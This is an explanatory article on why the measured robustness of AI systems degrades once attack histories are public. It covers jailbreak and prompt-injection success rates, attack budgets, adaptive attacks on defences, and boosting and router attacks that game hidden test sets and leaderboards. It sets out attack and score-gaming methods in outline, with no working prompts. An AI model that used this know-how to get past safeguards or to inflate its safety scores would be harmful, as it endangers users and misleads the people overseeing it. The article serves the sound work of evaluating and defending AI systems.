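# How public attack histories erode the measured robustness of deployed AI systems

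## What a robustness score means once earlier attacks are public

Companies that build AI systems train them to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. To test these safeguards, the companies and outside evaluators attack the systems, a practice called red teaming. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines red teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities. Evaluators usually quantify the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Developers cite a low rate as evidence that a system is robust, and a falling rate as evidence that a new version improves on the last.

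A robustness score gives a system's measured robustness, meaning its resistance to attack under the conditions of one evaluation. Those conditions can change while the system stays the same. Every deployed system builds up an attack history, a record of earlier attempts that includes whatever people can see of the responses and of which attempts worked. Once that record is public, later attackers can build on what earlier ones found and developers can fix the weaknesses they have seen, but the published score stays the same.

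### Two kinds of attack, and the budget behind them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon. A prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker plants the text in material the system will read, such as an email that an AI assistant opens for its owner. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose wishes are violated. A jailbreak is used by the user against the wishes of the model's designer, while a prompt injection is used by an outsider against the user, who may lose private data or find that the assistant has deleted files or sent emails without permission.

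Safeguards against both have improved, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers still succeed at a high rate. That rate depends a good deal on how many attempts they get. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50 percent of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7 percent chance, so either figure could be reported for the same safeguards.

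The allowance of ten attempts is an attack budget, which an evaluator can also state in hours or money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses dollars. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. In July 2026, their random search found one for Grok 4.5 at a cost of about $58 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $278. It found none for two other leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

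### Why the rate does not belong to the system alone

Timm and colleagues ran a second search on the same systems, using the same stock of 67 techniques. The first search drew 1,000 combinations at random, and 63 of them (6 percent) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. For the second, one experienced red-teamer put together 500 combinations, favoring techniques with a good track record, and 385 of them (77 percent) were universal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2 percent and 46 percent. The red-teamer had not tuned the combinations to either model. The results differed mostly because the red-teamer remembered what tends to work, which is close to having a private attack history. Because only one expert took part, the size of the gap should not be taken as typical.

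A robustness score depends as much on the requests used in the test as on the attackers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found some that the providers' rules, on any reasonable reading, don't forbid, such as a request for tips on using dating apps. In the category on political activities, they judged one request in ten a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A high attack success rate on requests like these is poor evidence that a system is unsafe.

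Many papers also report attack success rates that count the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison of two attack methods on Meta's model Llama 2, with reported rates of 89 and 31 percent. The first method drew 392 responses to each harmful request, used a scoring model to choose the most promising, and counted the request as a success if that response passed. The second drew only one response per request. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap may be due more to the number of responses than to the attacks. To measure the effect of repetition without any attack technique, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests undisguised to a small Llama 2 model, fifty times each, with the model set to vary its responses widely.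 At least one response counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests, though the mildness of some requests will have raised that figure.

A person or program also has to decide whether an attack succeeded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, notes that the field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies only require that the model does not refuse. Others require a real attempt at an answer, and still others require an answer that serves the harmful purpose.

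An automated judge then makes mistakes in applying the definition. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected effect. If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

reported rate = (share of true successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

The judge that Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6 percent of successful attacks in a check against human labels, and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes. At those error rates, a true success rate of 50 percent would be measured as 39 percent, making a weak system look stronger. A true rate of 0.5 percent would be measured as 2.7 percent, making a strong system look several times weaker. These figures illustrate the effect but don't correct their results, because the check used a partly balanced sample.

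Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the attack method, scoring rule, threat model and sampling. Changing any of these other factors can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model by the goals, the criterion of success and the conditions of the attack, including what information the attacker has. When a working attack becomes public, that information changes, and so does the quantity an evaluator would need to estimate. The old score can still be a sound estimate of how the system fares against people who have not seen the attack, but not against those who have.

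### What an attack history can reveal

Histories differ in how much they show. Roughly from least to most useful, an informed attacker may learn:

1. That others have attacked the system, and perhaps how many times and with what goals.
2. Which attempts succeeded. Even without their text, a newcomer then knows that a goal is within reach.
3. Scores, meaning numbers that show how close each attempt came. These allow an attacker to rank the failures and build on the better ones.
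4. The full responses, in which a partial answer or the wording of a refusal may hint at what the safeguards reacted to.
5. The text of a working attack, which spares the newcomer most of the search.
6. Details of the defence, such as what a filter looks for and in what order the checks run.

Security researchers make similar distinctions about what attackers learn from their own attempts. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on classifiers where the attacker sees the model's confidence scores from the more restrictive case where the attacker sees only the final decision. They call an attacker with no inside knowledge "black-box" and one with full knowledge of the system "white-box", with degrees of partial knowledge in between. A public attack history can move people toward the white-box end of this scale even if they have never queried the system.

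The order of the list is not strict. A forum post containing only a working attack could be more useful than a complete description of the defence. Nasr and colleagues give one example of how much the last item can add. Their automated search beat a defence called MELON 76 percent of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of its design. Most of the search's success therefore did not depend on knowing the design. Still, security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design, and an evaluation that withholds it from the testers gives the defence an advantage it may not keep.

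Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last, has run only one trial. Independent repetition means starting again with another operator or random seed and no shared state. A public record of attacks is shared state, so a hundred people who read each other's successes supply fewer than a hundred independent tests, however many attempts they log.

### Two ways for a score to flatter

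An older robustness score can overstate how well a system resists attacks now, even if the system hasn't changed. The evaluator tested it against people who had no public record of earlier attacks to learn from, and attackers who now have that record are more likely to succeed.

A new score can also overstate resistance because developers have fitted their defences to the attacks in the test. This is easiest with static attacks, which are fixed in advance. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence or the system's earlier responses, are harder to prepare for. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The gap cannot be attributed entirely to fitting, because their attackers also had far more computing power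 than the original tests allowed.

Maple and colleagues keep the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark secret because, they argue, developers can train against public prompts and raise a score without making the system more robust. Their results may show signs of such training. Across eight systems, unsafe responses rose from 11 percent on plain harmful requests to 19 percent when a jailbreak disguised the same requests. But three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. These systems may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a familiar jailbreak, in which case an unfamiliar disguise might not trigger the refusal. Maple and colleagues also consider it possible that the systems were really more robust, that the judge made errors, or that the models failed to understand the disguised requests.

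This kind of secrecy protects only part of the test. The benchmark draws its attacks from known techniques, so a developer can prepare for them without seeing the prompts. Even a fully hidden test set, or holdout, leaks a little information with every score developers receive, and there are formal results on the rate of this leakage. Hiding the test also doesn't stop attackers elsewhere from learning.

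As attackers learn, the success rate rises, and as developers fit their systems to known attacks, the reported rate falls, so scores can stay steady while a good deal of both is happening. Some patches do make a system harder to attack, but it is difficult to tell how much of an improvement would survive an attack the developer has not seen. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected that providers had blocked widely circulated prompts word for word, but that the underlying mechanism would still work in a fresh version.

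### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests a new assistant before release. The testers have seen no earlier attacks on it, and one attempt in 200 succeeds. Some weeks after release, someone posts an attack that works half the time, so the next attacker needs two attempts on average instead of 200. The developer then patches the system, and variants of the posted attack succeed once in 20 attempts.

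| Attacker | Success per attempt | Average attempts needed | Chance that the system withstands ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not seen the post | 1 in 200 | 200 | 95% |
| Uses the posted attack before the patch | 1 in 2 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Uses variants of it after the patch | 1 in 20 | 20 | 60% |

The last column is the system's effective robustness for a budget of ten, which is the chance that it withstands ten attempts by an attacker who knows the history so far. (The phrase has another meaning in work on image classifiers.) With a success rate p per attempt and a budget of k attempts, effective robustness is (1 − p)^k. This assumes that every attempt has the same odds and that attackers learn nothing from their own failures, which is not quite true of real systems. If the 1 in 200 came from a few goals that always work and many that never do, ten attempts at one goal would achieve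 no more than one attempt. The average success rate alone is therefore not enough to determine how well a system withstands repeated attempts.

The launch report would give a success rate of 1 in 200. That figure is correct for people who have not seen the post, and if the developer repeats the launch test after the patch with testers who also have not seen it, the result may well be the same. The rate is also hard to measure precisely. A test of 200 attempts would have a 37 percent chance of recording no successes, and by Kaur's calculation, even a test of 520 independent prompts with no successes rules out only rates above 0.57 percent.

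The figure of 1 in 2 applies to people who read the post in the days or weeks before the patch. Unless an evaluation happens to fall in that window, the only person who might publish that figure is the one who posted the attack.

After the patch, the developer would probably report an attack success rate of 1 in 20, and could fairly describe it as a 90 percent reduction. That rate is still ten times the launch figure, and it applies only to people who try the variants the developer tested. Someone who works out what the patch detects might succeed more often. If the developer had tested only the exact text of the post, and the patch always blocked that text, the reported rate would be zero.

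An evaluator might prefer to sample all attackers together. If one in ten had read the post, the pooled rate would be about 5.5 percent before the patch and 1 percent after it. Neither figure would match the rate for attackers who had read the post or for those who hadn't.

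## Theory: what repeated feedback does to a hidden test set or leaderboard

Researchers in adaptive data analysis, a field between statistics and computer science, have worked out how badly a developer can overfit to a hidden test set by learning only from its scores. Their results concern ordinary prediction benchmarks, where an evaluator counts a model's correct answers. Collections of attacks meet the assumptions less well, but this section starts with ordinary benchmarks because the arithmetic is easier to follow.

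### Models fixed in advance

Suppose an evaluator draws n test items independently from some population and scores a model on them. Through sampling luck, the score will differ somewhat from the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the whole population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance of an error larger than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k models, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this bound:

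P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

An evaluator who accepts a failure chance of β therefore needs n ≥ ln(2k/β) / (2ε²) items, which is of order log(k)/ε². For an error of 2 percentage points and a 5 percent chance of failure, this is about 4,600 items for one model, 12,100 for 400 models and 21,900 for a million. The required test set grows slowly with the number of models, but halving the error quadruples it.

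The bound holds only if the developer chose all k models without any knowledge of the test items. Hoeffding's inequality assumes a fixed model and random items. If the developer uses the first model's score to design the second, the second model depends on the items, and the inequality no longer applies to it directly.

The argument works again if we count every model the developer might have built under every possible sequence of scores. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so after k − 1 scores there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible next models. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to k, and so does the required size of the test set. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives the required size as order k/ε² for exact scores, compared with log(k)/ε² for questions fixed in advance.

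### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt devised an attack that does nearly this much damage without any knowledge of the questions. Here is a slightly stronger version of it, on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions:

1. Fill in 400 answer sheets by flipping coins, and submit each one. The scores will average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of half a point.
2. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below half. A sheet that scored 49.6 percent now scores 50.4. After this step the sheets average 50.4 percent.
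3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the 400 sheets, and submit the result.

An edge of 0.4 points barely matters on one sheet, but the vote adds the edges together. On any one question, about 201.6 of the 400 sheets are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. That average is 0.16 standard deviations above a tie, so the majority is right 56.3 percent of the time. On fresh questions the same procedure scores 50 percent, because its answers are still coin flips. In Blum and Hardt's version, the attacker drops the bad sheets instead of reversing them, which would give about 54.5 percent here.

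Simply picking the best of the 400 sheets would yield a score of about 51.5 percent. For 401 sheets fixed in advance, Hoeffding's bound gives a 95 percent probability that no score is off by more than 2.2 points, but the voted sheet's score is off by 6.3.

The attack gains about 0.32·√(k/n), where k is the number of sheets and n is the number of questions, as long as the gain is small. An evaluator would need around 100,000 questions to limit the gain from 400 sheets to 2 percentage points, whereas 12,100 were enough for models fixed in advance.

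Blum and Hardt tried their version of the attack on a simulated competition modelled on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests. Of 12,000 answers, 4,000 counted towards the public score. The final submission's public score rose well above its true value, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed near 50 percent. The attacker did not need to know which answers counted. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to hinder the attack. Rounding starts to hinder it only when coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of answers that count towards the public score, or 1.6 percentage points here.

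### Noise and the reusable holdout

An evaluator can weaken the attack by adding random noise to each score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, it is much larger than the real differences between the sheets, which are about half a point. The attacker then mistakenly reverses many sheets, and the gain from voting falls from 6.3 points to about 1.5. However, the noise also makes the reported scores less accurate, typically by a point or two.

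The theory behind this uses differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A procedure is differentially private if replacing any single item in the data barely changes the probabilities of its outputs. Formally, for any two data sets that differ in one item and any set of possible outputs,

P(output | first data set) ≤ e^γ · P(output | second data set) + δ,

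where γ and δ are small. The procedure has to be random for this to hold, hence the noise.

A privacy guarantee also limits overfitting. A model overfits when it suits the particular items in the test set. If swapping any one item for another would barely change the probability of the reported scores, it would also barely change the probability that the developer builds a given model from them. Each item is then nearly as good a test of the model as a fresh one. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) established this link. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains two properties that make it practical: nothing a developer later does with private scores can make them less private, and the privacy losses from successive scores add up predictably.

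Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, built a reusable holdout on this basis, with a procedure they call Thresholdout. The developer has a training set and may study it freely. The evaluator has the holdout, a threshold T and a budget B of corrections. For each model that the developer submits:

1. The evaluator computes the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
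2. The evaluator compares the gap between the two averages with T plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, the evaluator returns the training score. The developer could have computed that alone, so the only news is that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the evaluator returns the holdout score plus noise, deducts one from B and draws part of the threshold's noise afresh.
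5. Once B reaches zero, the evaluator stops answering.

The noise in step 2 matters as much as the noise in step 4. Without it, a developer could submit a series of slightly different models, find the exact point where the answer changes, and work out the holdout score from that.

For m submissions and a permitted error of τ, Dwork and colleagues prove that a holdout of the following order is enough:

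(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The required holdout size depends only logarithmically on the number of submissions. It grows mainly with the number of corrections, so a developer can check an enormous number of models as long as few of them overfit the training set. But the constants are large. For 1,000 submissions, an error of 5 points, 95 percent confidence and a limit of one correction, the proved bound requires about 7 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those settings for direct use, and ran their experiments with much looser ones.

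In the main experiment, the training set and the holdout had 10,000 items each. Every item had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no model could truly do better than 50 percent. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier's estimated accuracy was over 63 percent. With Thresholdout, set to a threshold of 4 points, the estimate stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, the label depended weakly on 20 of the attributes, and the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

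### What it costs to answer every question

Thresholdout saves data by revealing almost nothing about most submissions. An evaluator who has to answer each of k adaptive questions accurately needs a larger test set. Bassily and colleagues show that with suitable noise a test set of order √k/ε² is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million questions, √k is 1,000, so adding noise requires far less data than reporting exact scores. It still requires far more than questions fixed in advance, for which the test set only has to grow logarithmically with k.

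Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that no method can improve much on √k in general. Their proof describes an adversary who knows the population and tries to learn which items the evaluator drew from it. The adversary's questions work like the watermarks that a film studio hides in each customer's copy to trace leaks. Any answer accurate enough to be useful reveals something about the items used to compute it. After about n² questions, the adversary has identified nearly the whole sample and can ask a question whose answer on the sample differs greatly from its answer on the population.

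The result applies to evaluators with realistic computing power, under standard cryptographic assumptions, when the data has enough attributes. If the number of attributes is of order n², the limit holds even for evaluators with unlimited computing power.

In theory, an evaluator can avoid this limit if the population contains only N possible items. The evaluator then needs order √(log N)·log(k)/ε³ test items, but the computing time grows with N. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) showed that this number is close to the best possible for methods whose answers match both the sample and the population. For methods that only have to match the population, the best known number is still larger than the proven lower bound by a factor of about 1/ε. This approach would not help with attacks written as text, because there are far too many possible texts.

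### The Ladder

A leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, which is easier than answering every question. Blum and Hardt used this to design the Ladder. If a new submission's error rate is lower than the best one on the board by more than a fixed step η, the evaluator publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the board doesn't change, and the developer learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

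Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the board can change only about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. A short message could therefore record the whole history by listing which submissions changed the board and the new value each time. The set of models the developer might have built in response is then far smaller than under exact scoring, so the earlier counting argument applies again. With a suitable step η, the error of the published best score is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

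The boosting attack does poorly against the Ladder. In a run of 400 random answer sheets, only six or seven on average beat all the earlier ones, even with no minimum step, so the attacker has few useful sheets to combine. When Blum and Hardt attacked a version of the Ladder that sets its own step, the bias was no larger than expected from the highest-scoring of k random sheets. They also used it to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, and the rankings hardly changed.

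*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added noise to the Ladder procedure and reduced its error from about n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), where n is the number of test items. Halving the error takes eight times as many items with the original Ladder, between five and six times as many with the noisy version, and four times as many when the models are fixed in advance. Hardt also showed that any further improvement would bring progress on the general problem of adaptive questions, where researchers have been stuck for years.

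For a fixed error, the required test set grows with the number of submissions k as follows:

| What the evaluator reports | Test set grows like | Growth when k rises from 100 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of models fixed in advance | log k | 3 times |
| Exact scores, each model depending on earlier ones | k | 10,000 times |
| Noisy scores, each model depending on earlier ones | √k | 100 times |
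| Only the best score so far, on one criterion | log k | about 3 times |

### Leaderboards with several criteria

Most language-model benchmarks report more than one number. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, asked what happens to the Ladder's guarantee when users can weight several criteria as they like and ask which model is best under each weighting. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows like log k. But it rises exponentially with the number of criteria, and once that number reaches some multiple of log k, the required size grows like √k, the same as for answering every question.

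This is because there are now many ways to be best. Take three models with error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks, submitted in that order. The second beats the first if the tasks count equally, and the third beats both if only the second task counts. Each changes some ranking, so the evaluator has to reveal something about each. With more criteria, many successive submissions can each take the lead under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi prove that the √k dependence remains even if the leaderboard shows only the name of the approximate winner.

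Allouah and Duchi then attacked stored results from four real benchmarks. The attacker picked two existing language models with complementary strengths and built thousands of "routers", which send each prompt to one of the two models at random. The attacker submitted them all, then combined the ones that the feedback favored into a final router by majority vote. Under scalar feedback, the leaderboard revealed a score only when a router set a new record on the overall average. Under Pareto feedback, it revealed a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The attacker had 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, and Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials.

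| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto (points) | Score gap, scalar (points) | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95% | 49% |

A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the genuine models on the reused test items but not on held-out items. No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial, so every one that ranked first on the reused items was a false winner.

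The score gap is the largest difference, over the whole run, between the best published score and the best score on held-out items. The table gives the 90th percentile across trials, so a typical trial had a smaller gap. Some of the gap is sampling error. LiveBench's reused set had only 204 items, so chance alone could move a score by a few points.

Much of the difference comes from how many routers each kind of feedback exposed. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker learned about roughly 1,000 random routers per trial under Pareto feedback and about two under scalar feedback. Requiring a minimum improvement of half a point before releasing anything cut the rate of false winners there to 67 percent under Pareto feedback and 8 percent under scalar feedback. Larger minimums reduced it further but began to hide real progress.

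This was a deliberate attack, and the pools of genuine models were small, with as few as seven for Open LLM. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the same problem occurs in ordinary model development.

### Ordinary reuse has done less damage than the theory allows

The best evidence on ordinary development comes from Kaggle contests. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, used for the scores contestants see, and a private part, used for the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared scores on the two parts across 120 contests and found little sign of adaptive overfitting. The effect was typically below 1 percentage point of accuracy among the best submissions, where one would most expect it.

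One of the contests, on speech recognition, drew 24,263 submissions against a public test set of 3,171 items. If the items had been yes-or-no questions, the boosting attack could have used that many random submissions to reach a public score of nearly 99 percent. The contest's top submissions actually scored about one point higher on the private test set than on the public one.

Roelofs and colleagues found exceptions. In one contest, the two parts of the test set were not random samples from the same source. In another, about 4,000 test items came from only seven people. A third contest had a public test set of 90 items. The best submissions also showed more statistically unusual gaps than each team's first submission, so some small-scale overfitting may well have occurred.

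After years of heavy use of the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, researchers built new test sets for both to check whether the scores were still reliable. Allouah and Duchi report that absolute accuracy shifted on the new images, but models that had done better on the old test mostly did better on the new one too. This is reassuring for people choosing between two models. It is less reassuring for robustness, where people rely on the score itself as well as the ranking. A system may still be the best on the market even if its attack success rate is 5 percent instead of the reported 1 percent.

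The gap between theory and practice has several possible explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. The number of possible answers may also matter. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that the worst-case bias of order √(k/n) applies to yes-or-no problems, and that with m possible answers it shrinks by a factor of roughly √m until k becomes large. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the factor could be around 30. The simplest explanation is that contestants were trying to build good models, and submitting random answer sheets doesn't help them do that.

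Commercial pressure could weaken this last explanation. Allouah and Duchi point to the high stakes of language-model rankings and cite *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, on developers' incentive to game them. One method is selective submission, where a developer tests several variants privately and publishes only the best result. This inflates scores even if the developer learns nothing from one variant to the next. If ten equally good variants have a true accuracy near 50 percent and the test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, the best score will be about 2.4 points too high on average. The bias grows slowly with the number of variants, as it does for any list of models fixed in advance, but a reader who sees only one published score cannot correct for it.

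### A collection of attacks as a holdout

A fixed collection of attacks can serve as the holdout. The developer submits successive versions of a system, the evaluator reports an attack success rate for each, and the developer uses it to decide what to change next. The developer may then overfit to the collection. The population is the full range of attacks the system will face in use, and the question is whether a lower success rate on the collection means a lower rate on the population.

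With small changes, the boosting attack also works on a hidden set of attacks. Suppose a filter always blocks 90 percent of a hidden set of 10,000 attacks. The other 10 percent look so much like harmless requests that the filter can block only half of them without also blocking too many harmless requests, which leaves an attack success rate of 5 percent. The developer submits 400 variants that decide the doubtful cases at random, reverses those decisions in the variants that did worse than average, and combines all 400 by majority vote. The combined filter blocks 69 percent of the doubtful attacks, and the reported success rate falls from 5 percent to about 3.1. The success rate on new attacks of the same kinds is still 5 percent. Few developers would do this on purpose, but a long series of small adjustments, each kept because the score improved, can have a similar but milder effect.

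The example works only if the filter must let harmless requests through. In an ordinary benchmark the correct answers are secret, but in a collection of attacks the developer knows that the right response is always to resist, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score without any overfitting. The evaluator therefore has to test harmless requests as well, which adds a second criterion. Many robustness evaluations also report separate results for each type of harm or attack. These breakdowns are useful, but Allouah and Duchi's result suggests that they make a hidden collection unreliable sooner than a single overall rate would.

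Some explanations for why ordinary benchmarks have held up well also look weaker for attacks. An attack usually either succeeds or fails, so the protection of having many possible answers may not apply. And developers have good reason to respond to each failure, especially a dangerous one, instead of waiting for a clear improvement in the total score.

**Independence.** Nearly all the numerical guarantees assume that the evaluator drew the items independently, but testers rarely build attack collections that way. They tend to take a few known techniques and apply each to many requests, so one patch may stop every variant of a technique. Suppose a collection has 1,000 attacks, 50 from each of 20 techniques, and outcomes within a technique have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual formula from survey statistics, the collection is worth about 39 independent attacks. The 95 percent error bound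 widens from about 4 points to about 22, even for a single system fixed in advance. The Kaggle contest with 4,000 items from seven people had the same weakness.

Dwork and colleagues extend part of their theory to data with dependent items, but with weaker bounds. The theory is therefore still useful when attacks resemble each other, although a collection of similar attacks is effectively a much smaller sample than the number of attacks in it.

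The more serious problem is that the theory assumes a fixed population of attacks. It compares a score on the holdout with performance on fresh items from the same source, but attackers change their methods when a defence blocks the old ones or when someone publishes a better one. A developer could avoid overfitting entirely and measure resistance to last year's attacks exactly, yet still be badly wrong about this year's. No amount of noise in the reported scores would fix this. Thresholdout has a related problem, because it works best when the developer's own attacks resemble the hidden ones. If the hidden collection contains many new techniques, the scores on the two sets will keep disagreeing and the budget of corrections will soon run out.

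**Averages.** The guarantees concern the average over the population, and an attacker who knows which technique works will not pick attacks at random.

The theory assumes that the developer sees only scores. Developers can train on public collections of attacks, so for those collections, experiments that test the same defence on both published and new attacks are a better guide than the theory. Even a secret collection can leak, because an evaluator who tests a model over the internet usually sends every attack to the developer's servers, where the developer could read it unless the two have agreed otherwise.

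The Ladder also suits robustness poorly because it reports the best result so far, and a new version of a system can be less robust than the one before. Users need to know how the current version performs, so anyone who runs an attack leaderboard would have to report declines too, which would reveal more about the hidden test set.

The formulas therefore give a rough idea of how misleading scores on a hidden test set can become under heavy reuse, but they cannot predict how fast a deployed system's measured robustness will decay. A test set of a few hundred attacks offers little protection. With 160 items, testing ten random variants and combining them by vote is enough to gain about 8 points on the doubtful cases.

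Attackers also learn from repeated feedback, but they can benefit from fitting one system's quirks. A trick that works on only one deployed system still lets the attacker break into that system, and it needs to transfer only if the attacker wants to use it elsewhere. A developer who overfits to a collection of known attacks, by contrast, gets a good score but no extra protection.

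## Theory: how much each visible response helps the next attacker

An attacker needs to find one working input, not estimate an average accurately. The relevant quantities are therefore how many attempts the search takes and how much earlier responses shorten it.

### Repeated attempts without learning

Suppose an attacker learns nothing and simply keeps trying. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

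1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | >99.9% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 6,931 |

If a developer makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is a serious obstacle for someone typing by hand, but a much smaller one for a program.

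For some systems, studying earlier responses would not help an attacker. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) constructs models that misbehave only on a small hidden set of inputs, scattered so that every query has the same chance of hitting one, whatever the earlier responses were. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, an attacker needs on the order of 1,000 queries. The weaknesses of real safeguards are less scattered. One technique often works for many requests, so the response to one attempt can help an attacker choose the next.

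### When some goals are harder than others

Evaluators usually average over a list of goals, and the average behaves differently from any single goal. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) analysed records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests usually fell much more slowly, as a power law proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. A few very hard requests caused the difference, because they dominate the average once attackers have succeeded on the easier ones. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such requests. Attackers succeeded on every request within the budget, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law allows.

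Two hypothetical systems illustrate the size of the effect. Each resists 99 percent of single attempts, so a test with one attempt per goal would rate them equal. On the first system, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, whatever the goal. On the second, the chance varies between goals according to a beta distribution (α = 0.5, β = 49.5), a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. After 100 attempts at each goal, attackers achieve 63 percent of the goals on the first system and 43 percent on the second. After 1,000 attempts, they achieve nearly all of them on the first and 78 percent on the second.

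Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the beta distribution to forecast large attacks from small ones. If n attempts per goal leave a certain share of goals unbroken, their forecast for a larger number N is

share unbroken after N = share unbroken after n × (n/N)^α,

where they estimate α from how the successes are spread over the goals. A smaller α means more very hard goals and a slower decline. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the repeated-attempts formula to each goal's observed success rate, was off by 12 points. It treats any goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, when the true chance may be 1 in 500.

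Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly alters the text of a request did worse on a single attempt than a model trained to write attacks. The random method had overtaken the trained model by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93 percent of the requests, compared with 75 percent for the trained model.

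Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work from Harvard, cover slow and fast growth with one formula. For large k, the chance that all k responses are safe is about

C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk),

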